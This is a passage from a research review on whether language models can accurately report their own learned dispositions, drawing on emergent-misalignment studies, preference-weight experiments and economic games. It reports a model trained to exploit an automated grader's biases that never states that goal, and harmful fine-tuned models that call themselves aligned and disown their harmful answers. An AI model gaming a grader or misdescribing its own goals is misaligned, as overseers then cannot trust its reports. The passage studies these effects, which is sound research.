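Even with the adapter, a model may not report the goal behind its behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on a model trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader. The model reported 16 of its 52 trained behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but never reported that it was trying to get high scores. A game-playing model might similarly report that it defects in the last round without reporting that its only goal is to earn points for itself.

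### Harmful models that rate themselves

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer can make a model harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1 by training them on false trivia answers or insecure code. They then reversed the training with correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models were and asked them to rate themselves.

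The self-ratings rose and fell with harmfulness. After the false trivia, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and self-rated misalignment rose from near zero to 0.62. After the correct trivia, the self-rating fell to 0.14, reversing more than three quarters of its rise, but harmfulness fell only to 0.43, reversing less than half. The harmfulness score uses the worst of ten answers to each question, so the self-ratings may have followed the models' typical answers more closely than these figures suggest.

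Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) used a wider range of training data and got a much less reassuring result. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad answer, then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
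|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and extreme-sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models trained on security and legal advice were among the most harmful, yet they identified with the aligned system every time. They also tended to disown their harmful answers. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, it was right 97% of the time if that answer was harmless and 14% of the time if it was very harmful. However, on other self-rating questions, these three models rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model rated itself.

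A model trained to exploit its partners in games might therefore still call itself cooperative. And if a model accurately reports what it learned from one kind of training, that doesn't show it will report what it learned from another.

### Preferences drawn at random

A disposition such as "risk-seeking" is simple enough for a model to report with a single word. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report something more detailed. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo. Each kind of choice involved five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher total

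U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value on that attribute, adjusted to a common scale.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights behind those choices. They then had the models make new choices and used these to work out the weights the models were applying. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models could not guess the weights from common sense because the weights were random, so a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

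Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested their reports for the other half. The table shows correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in choices and intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights reported and weights used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights reported by the original model and weights used by the fine-tuned one | 0.10 | −0.01 |
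| Weights reported and weights used, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The fine-tuned models had information that the original models lacked. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 accounts for 55%. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

Training on reports also improved the models' reports for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into them. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the models had to use common sense about what a character such as Jean Valjean would want. Another model with the same common sense might have reported the weights just as well.

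The use of characters also makes the main result harder to interpret. The models can't have learned a single label for themselves, since they had to keep 100 sets of preferences apart. But a model might learn that Macbeth likes low ceilings the way a reader would, from what he does. Its report would then be accurate about Macbeth, and the model might still not know how it chooses when it isn't playing a part.

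### A fact stored during training

Fine-tuning could make a model choose gambles and separately make it more likely to call itself risk-seeking. Its report would then be true, but it would come from a stored fact and wouldn't depend on the disposition. Similarly, someone who joins the navy may start getting up at five and also start calling themselves an early riser. If they later leave and sleep until nine, they may still describe themselves that way.

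Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this problem causal bypassing because training produces the report without going through the disposition. Betley and colleagues had raised the possibility themselves, as had Plunkett and colleagues. Singh and colleagues, who require evidence that a model represents its own states, make the same point about the random weights.

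Whether a model recalls a stored fact about its disposition or draws on the disposition itself matters most in unfamiliar situations. A model that has stored "I retaliate" can correctly report how it responds to an ordinary betrayal, but it can't tell from that fact what it would do if retaliating greatly reduced its own payoff. A report that draws on the disposition could change with the situation.

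Some of the evidence fits the stored-fact explanation. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that their models' patterns of internal activity for harmful behaviour were nearly unrelated to those for self-assessment. This suggests that training can change one without the other, which would explain how a model could become harmful and still call itself aligned.

Other evidence is ambiguous. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the self-reports by adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, without retraining it. Wang and colleagues had earlier found the same for risky choices, and Lindsey takes Wang's result as a sign that the self-reports come at least partly from introspection. A single pattern seems unlikely to encode both a disposition and a separate fact about it. But a pattern that represents the idea of risk could make a model more likely both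 to choose the riskier lottery and to use the word "risk". The choice and the report would then share a cause without the model having examined how it chooses.

Morris and Plunkett argued that one existing experiment avoided the problem: Lindsey's test of whether a model notices a concept inserted into its internal activity. There is no obvious way that inserting the idea of capital letters would make a model report an insertion unless the model detected the change. They later accepted that even this test might not rule out causal bypassing. The test also has little bearing on whether a model can describe a disposition. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models could often detect an insertion without knowing what it was. When Qwen3 235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time.

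Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained Qwen3 32B on the choices of 100 characters and measured its choices and reports as training went on. After 1,000 steps, the weights it used in its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it used. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers never trained it on reports, so accurate reports can emerge from training on choices alone, but only long after the choices are good.

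Atkinson and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the preferences seemed to have moved to earlier layers by the time the reports became accurate. They suggest that this let the model's existing mechanisms for describing things use the preferences. To test this, they trained a smaller model, Qwen3 14B, whose reports were normally poor. Its reports became much more accurate when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

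Finally, they compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. For each model, they measured which of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The average similarity between these two sets of weights was 0.34 in the more accurate models and 0.08 in the less accurate ones, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same weights matter for both.

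This is evidence against the idea that the report comes from a stored fact wholly separate from the disposition, at least in this task. If the same weights produce both the choice and the report, changing the preference should also change the report. A model that reports accurately but scores low might be reciting a stored fact, but its score alone doesn't show this, because the two groups' scores overlap. The test also used invented shopping preferences, so it is unclear whether the result extends to how a model plays against an opponent.

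Models are least likely to be relying on a stored fact when they report states that change from word to word. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report some of these states, such as which part of the network processed a given word.

### Selfish and moral players

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* comes closest to applying this method to cooperation. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o to be selfish and another to be moral, using 400 examples for each. Every example was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing.

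The selfish player maximises its own expected points. The moral player gives equal weight to its own expected points and to what it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy. In one example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. After the first player cooperates, a selfish second player defects to get 90 instead of 81. A moral second player cooperates, because two players who both reward cooperation would earn 81 each.

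The researchers then tested the models in new prisoner's dilemmas, and in trust and ultimatum games, which were absent from the training data. The table shows average percentages.

| Second player's move | Original GPT-4o | Selfish | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after cooperation | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Cooperates after defection | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Returns money in the trust game | 95 | 55 | 88 |
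| Accepts an unequal split in the ultimatum game | 92 | 56 | 49 |

The original GPT-4o's 2% depends on the prompt. It kept cooperating with defectors when the researchers used the instructions written for human participants.

The selfish model didn't always behave selfishly outside the prisoner's dilemma. It returned money in more than half of the trust games, even though keeping everything would have earned it more. When the other player kept 85 points and offered it 15, it rejected the offer every time, although rejecting left it with only 10. "I maximise my own points" would therefore describe its play poorly, even though that is what it was trained to do. To score a model's self-description, researchers have to measure the disposition it learned, which may differ from the one they intended.

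In the game experiments, the researchers asked the models for their moves and what they expected the other player to do, but didn't ask them to describe their own goals. In another experiment, the researchers asked how willing the models would be to buy a self-driving car that might sacrifice its passengers, but the models made no actual purchases to compare with their answers.

Even a correct self-description from these models would prove little. The selfish model's training examples stated that its objective was to maximise its expected payoff, and included step-by-step calculations of the best move. If the model later described itself the same way, it might only be repeating its training text.

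### An experiment on cooperation

An experiment could train each copy of a model to maximise its own points plus w times the other player's, with w chosen at random for each copy. A copy with a negative w would give up some of its own points to make the other player worse off. The training data could be 400 prisoner's dilemmas with random payoffs. The model would move second, knowing the other player's move, so its choice wouldn't depend on its expectations. The examples would have neutral labels such as L and R, a one-letter answer, and no mention of goals or reasons.

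A single weight also determines what a player should do in other games. The table uses the payoffs from the beginning of this report, where players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the public-goods game, each dollar given costs the giver 50 cents and earns the other three players $1.50 in total.

| Weight w | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Public-goods game | Offers accepted out of $100 |
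|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | defects | defects | gives nothing | above $33.33 |
| 0 | defects | defects | gives nothing | any positive offer |
| 0.5 | defects | cooperates | gives everything | any offer |
| 0.8 | cooperates | cooperates | gives everything | any offer |

The third row is especially useful because it is the opposite of tit-for-tat. A player who cooperates with a defector loses 1 point and gives the other player 4, while one who cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 and gives 3. A player who weights the other's points at 0.5 therefore cooperates only with defectors. A model that guessed from common sense would almost certainly get this pattern wrong.

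In separate conversations, the researchers would ask each copy to describe how it plays and to say how many points it would give up for the other player to gain or lose 10. They would also quote public-goods and ultimatum prompts, which the training data would leave out, and ask the copy to predict its moves. They would compare the answers with the weight estimated from the copy's actual moves.

The original model would answer the same questions as a control, and the researchers would check whether each copy's answers fit its own moves better than they fit the other copies' moves. They should also ask every copy about AI systems in general. *Strangers to Themselves* found that answers to this question predicted ordinary models' behaviour about as well as answers about the model itself, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.24. As another control, the original model could read the 400 training examples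 in its prompt and estimate the weight from them. If its estimate were as accurate as the fine-tuned copy's, the copy's report could still be useful, but it wouldn't be evidence of privileged access.

The experiment would need many copies. If reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.79 with 20 copies, and from 0.38 to 0.67 with 100. If the researchers also trained the copies to report their weights, they would have to measure the copies' moves again afterwards. *Strangers to Themselves* found that fine-tuning a model on its own record changed the behaviour it was learning to predict, so its answers partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning.

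Two more tests would help show whether the copies were reciting a stored fact. The first is the earlier test of adding a sentence, such as "Think about fair outcomes", to both the game prompt and the quoted prompt. In the second, researchers would switch off the newly trained weights that matter most for a copy's moves, until it played like the original model again. If the copy still described itself as willing to pay to hurt the other player, its description couldn't be coming from the disposition, which would be gone.

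## Do larger models and reasoning training narrow the gap?

Training a model to reason can change how it plays the prisoner's dilemma, even though developers don't choose how it will play. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play 100 one-shot games each. Of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 games and o1, a reasoning model, cooperated in 16.

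A change like this can make a model look better at predicting itself when it isn't. Suppose both models predicted the textbook move, defection. GPT-4o's prediction would be off by 95 points and o1's by only 16, although neither would be based on self-knowledge. Evidence that reasoning or size changes a model's moves is therefore not evidence that it changes the agreement between predictions and moves.

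### Reasoning and the moves

Li and Shirado compared four pairs of models. Their public-goods game has the same returns as the one Wang and colleagues used, but each player must contribute everything or nothing.

| Model | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in the public-goods game | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 50% |
| o1 | 16% | 20% | 42% |
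| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3% | 2% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96% | 93% | 32% |

The reasoning version was less generous in every comparison, but by very different amounts. Only the Claude comparison used the same model with reasoning switched on and off, and its cooperation barely fell. The other comparisons used separately trained models, so the differences may come from their training rather than from reasoning before each move. DeepSeek-V3 defected almost every time even though it is not a reasoning model.

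In another experiment, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o break the public-goods decision into steps. Its contribution rate fell from 96% with a single step to 33% with fifteen, and most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one five-step list ended with a step about ensuring self-interest. Pal and colleagues made models defect constantly with a single sentence of that kind, so some of the drop may come from the wording of the steps.

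*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer public-goods game, in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens to contribute or keep. It also chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members got another 20 tokens, which they could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Four ordinary models contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6. In o1-mini's games, 69% of contributions were 5 tokens or less.

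But OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, giving 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. It also punished more and earned less. At high effort it earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 that players get if nobody contributes or sanctions anyone. The high-effort figures come from a single run. All the reasoning models in the study were OpenAI's, so its results can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of that company's training.

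*The Memory Curse* tested seven open models, each with and without written reasoning before its decisions. Copies of a model played up to 500 rounds of four games and could see between 0 and 80 earlier rounds. When they could see 80, reasoning lowered cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and game, raised it in 4 and made no difference in 7, though some of these changes are smaller than the variation between runs. The table shows how large the effect can be in either direction.

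| Model and game | Earlier rounds in view | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 99.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 100% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prisoner's dilemma | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trust game | 80 | 100% | 6.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, public-goods game | 80 | 0% | 53.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout, traveler's dilemma | 20 | 0.6% | 100% |

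The last row exaggerates the change. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount from 2 to 5, the lower claimant gains a bonus at the other's expense, and only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. Llama 4 Scout earned 4.00 per round without reasoning, so it probably claimed 4 in nearly every round.

Reasoning had its most consistent effect in the prisoner's dilemma with no earlier rounds visible, where all seven models cooperated less when they reasoned. Choices made without reasoning could be erratic. Without reasoning, Gemma contributed in 0% of public-goods rounds at eight of the nine memory lengths, but in 79% when it could see exactly three earlier rounds. A correct prediction of its choice with two rounds visible would therefore have been badly wrong with three.

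### Size, generation and the moves

Cooperation doesn't change steadily as models improve, so a forecaster can't extrapolate from older models to newer ones. In the games that Affonso ran with 25 models, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini). Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) and 56.8% (Gemini 3). The thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time, only slightly less than the ordinary version. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small Haiku models about 40%. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, generation or ability to reason.

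Models with similar overall cooperation rates can also play differently at the end of a game. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. If each model described itself as usually cooperative, that would be wrong for Gemini in the final round, the only one where its partner can't retaliate.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, asked nine models for ten decisions each in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. One of the defectors was Gemini 3 Flash, which cooperated 56.8% of the time in Affonso's games. Ten decisions is a small sample, since a model that cooperates a fifth of the time would still defect in all ten about one time in nine. But the contrast is large enough to suggest that Gemini plays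 the two kinds of game differently.

Kundu and colleagues then told the models how similar the other player's decisions were to their own, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and reached constant cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of runs at 80% similarity, then went back to defecting as similarity rose further. This would be a good self-prediction test, because Claude's pattern would be hard to guess from general knowledge of AI models.

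The same paper cites a finding from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models express more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory. On that theory, players should treat their own choice as evidence of what a similar player will choose, which gives them a reason to cooperate with a copy of themselves. This finding is about what models say, while Kundu and colleagues measured the moves of other models, so the two results don't show whether a model that endorses the theory also acts on it.

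### Self-prediction in larger models

Laine and colleagues published a set of tests in 2024 that included self-prediction. In one task that Lindsey describes, two decision rules fitted a scenario equally well, and the model had to predict which it would use. Every model did only slightly better than chance. The same problem arises in a repeated game after a run of mutual cooperation, which fits tit-for-tat and grim trigger equally well.

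More capable models may be better at predicting themselves. In Binder and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5 had almost none of the advantage in predicting itself that stronger models had. But this trend covers only three models, all trained for the task.

*Strangers to Themselves* makes the broadest comparison so far, between six small and medium-sized models and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of its tests is an economic game. In a typical test, the researchers measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each school subject when a user objects, and asked the model to predict those rates. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual rates, so it rewards a model for knowing in which subjects it does this most often. A model that predicted every rate 30 percentage points too low could still score a perfect 1.

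When the models had only a description of the situation, larger models scored 0.02 higher than smaller ones on four tests, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. When they could see the exact test questions, the larger models scored 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32. Neither difference is significant, but the intervals are wide enough that a modest improvement is possible. The larger models' predictions also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, so any improvement would be in predicting AI models in general.

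The researchers ran the three larger models with and without a small amount of reasoning. The table shows how much reasoning changed the correlations.

| Prediction | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| About itself, from a description | −0.16 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| About itself, seeing the test questions | −0.03 | +0.06 | +0.19 |
| About AI agents in general, seeing the test questions | −0.05 | +0.26 | +0.28 |

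For GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, reasoning helped more with the question about AI agents in general than with the question about themselves. This suggests that they used reasoning to work through the test questions rather than to draw on anything particular to themselves. With reasoning on, other models' average behaviour predicted Claude's behaviour less well, by 0.22. Claude's behaviour had become more distinctive, which left more for self-knowledge to explain, but its predictions did not improve.

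Naphade and colleagues scored models on predicting which side of an ethical dilemma a model takes after reasoning, and these scores didn't rise consistently with model size either. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, at 70%, and Hermes 4 405B lowest, at 54%. But the scores appear to include predictions about other models, so they are weak evidence about self-prediction.

### How reasoning could help or hurt a prediction

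A model that can reason before it predicts its move can write out the payoffs, work through the decision as it would in a real game, and report the move it reaches. If it has to answer immediately, it must do all of this internally, which Binder and colleagues found models could do only for short, simple outputs.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) found a similar benefit in a different task. In a text game, characters move objects between containers while others leave and re-enter the room. The player can pay to ask a teammate what a container holds, and should do so only if someone might have changed the contents while the player was outside. Without reasoning, none of the 28 models did notably better than chance at this, and newer models were no better than older ones, even though the newest matched people at tracking what *other* characters knew. With reasoning,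 several recent models matched people on both. But the model only had to work out from the story what its character had seen, which doesn't require knowing its own tendencies.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models for the smallest change to a case that would reverse their own decision about it. In one version, the models had to propose a change, imagine meeting the altered case in a new conversation, and predict what they would decide. This hardly changed the overall results, and the predictions in the models' written reasoning were often wrong.

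A model that simulates a single game to predict its play gets only one draw, even if the simulation is accurate. Its yes-or-no predictions will still have the right frequency over many runs, but if the researcher asks for a percentage, the model may answer 0% or 100%.

Reasoning can widen the gap when it changes the model's move but not its prediction. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it chose in a single step and 33% of the time after fifteen reasoning steps. If it predicted its move without reasoning, and the prediction matched its single-step choices, it would overestimate its contribution rate after fifteen steps by 63 percentage points. A model may also underestimate its cooperation if it reasons about the question, concludes that a rational player defects, and predicts defection, but then cooperates when it has to move immediately.

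How often this happens depends on whether reasoning changes the decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models that decide whether to call a software tool. A simple classifier could read the decision from a model's internal activity before the model wrote anything, and in some cases before it had produced any reasoning. Pushing that activity towards the other decision flipped the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. If models chose their moves in games this way, an immediate prediction could be right because the decision already existed.

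Reasoning can change a model's move. The DeepSeek model that Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube studied became much more likely to defect against a player that always cooperated as it reasoned. A prediction made without reasoning first may still be right, because GPT-5.2 could apparently anticipate some of the effect of its own reasoning in ethical dilemmas.

### Switching reasoning on and off separately

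No published experiment seems to have compared self-predictions in economic games across model sizes, or to have controlled reasoning separately for predicting and for playing. *Strangers to Themselves* turned reasoning on or off for both at once. Naphade and colleagues let GPT-5.2 reason at five levels of effort before choosing, but allowed no reasoning before predictions and left that comparison to future work.

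The missing test of whether reasoning narrows the gap needs a single model whose reasoning can be switched off, because models such as GPT-4o and o1 also differ in training. The model would play the same game 200 times with reasoning on and 200 times with it off. In separate conversations, researchers would quote the game prompt and ask the model to predict its move. One version of the question would say that the model could reason before moving, and the other that it could not. Researchers would ask each version 200 times with reasoning on and 200 times with it off. Whenever reasoning is off, the model has to reply with a single word, because otherwise it could reason in its answer.

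The first row below uses Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma with no history shown. The other rows are invented to show what different explanations would predict. "Quick" means without reasoning.

| | Quick prediction of quick play | Quick prediction of reasoned play | Reasoned prediction of quick play | Reasoned prediction of reasoned play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cooperation | 100% | 36% | 100% | 36% |
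| The model reports whatever it would choose at that moment | 100% | 100% | 36% | 36% |
| Reasoning makes predictions more accurate | 70% | 70% | 100% | 36% |
| The model always gives the textbook answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the predictions are perfect when the model reasons before both predicting and playing or before neither, and 64 points off when it reasons before only one. Researchers who tested only the matched settings would find no gap and conclude that the model predicts its own play well. In the third row, reasoning before the prediction removes errors of 30 and 34 points. In the last row, reasoning before play cuts the error from 100 points to 36 because the model's play moves closer to the textbook answer, while its predictions stay the same.

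The researchers should also ask other models the same questions, and ask the target model about AI agents in general. If reasoning improves those predictions just as much, then reasoning has made the model better at analyzing games, which is useful but isn't self-knowledge.

Researchers could test the effect of size by repeating the experiment with models of different sizes from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. The game and the amount of history shown would matter, because a model that nearly always makes the same choice can predict its own play well by always giving the same answer. In *The Memory Curse*, with reasoning and 80 rounds of history in view, the smaller model cooperated in 21% of prisoner's dilemma rounds and the larger one in 100%, so the larger model could score perfectly by always predicting cooperation. In the public-goods game, both contributed about 5%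 of the time or less, so either could do well by predicting that it would give nothing. With no history in view, the smaller model cooperated in 47% of prisoner's dilemma rounds and the larger one in 42%, so neither could do well by always making the same prediction.
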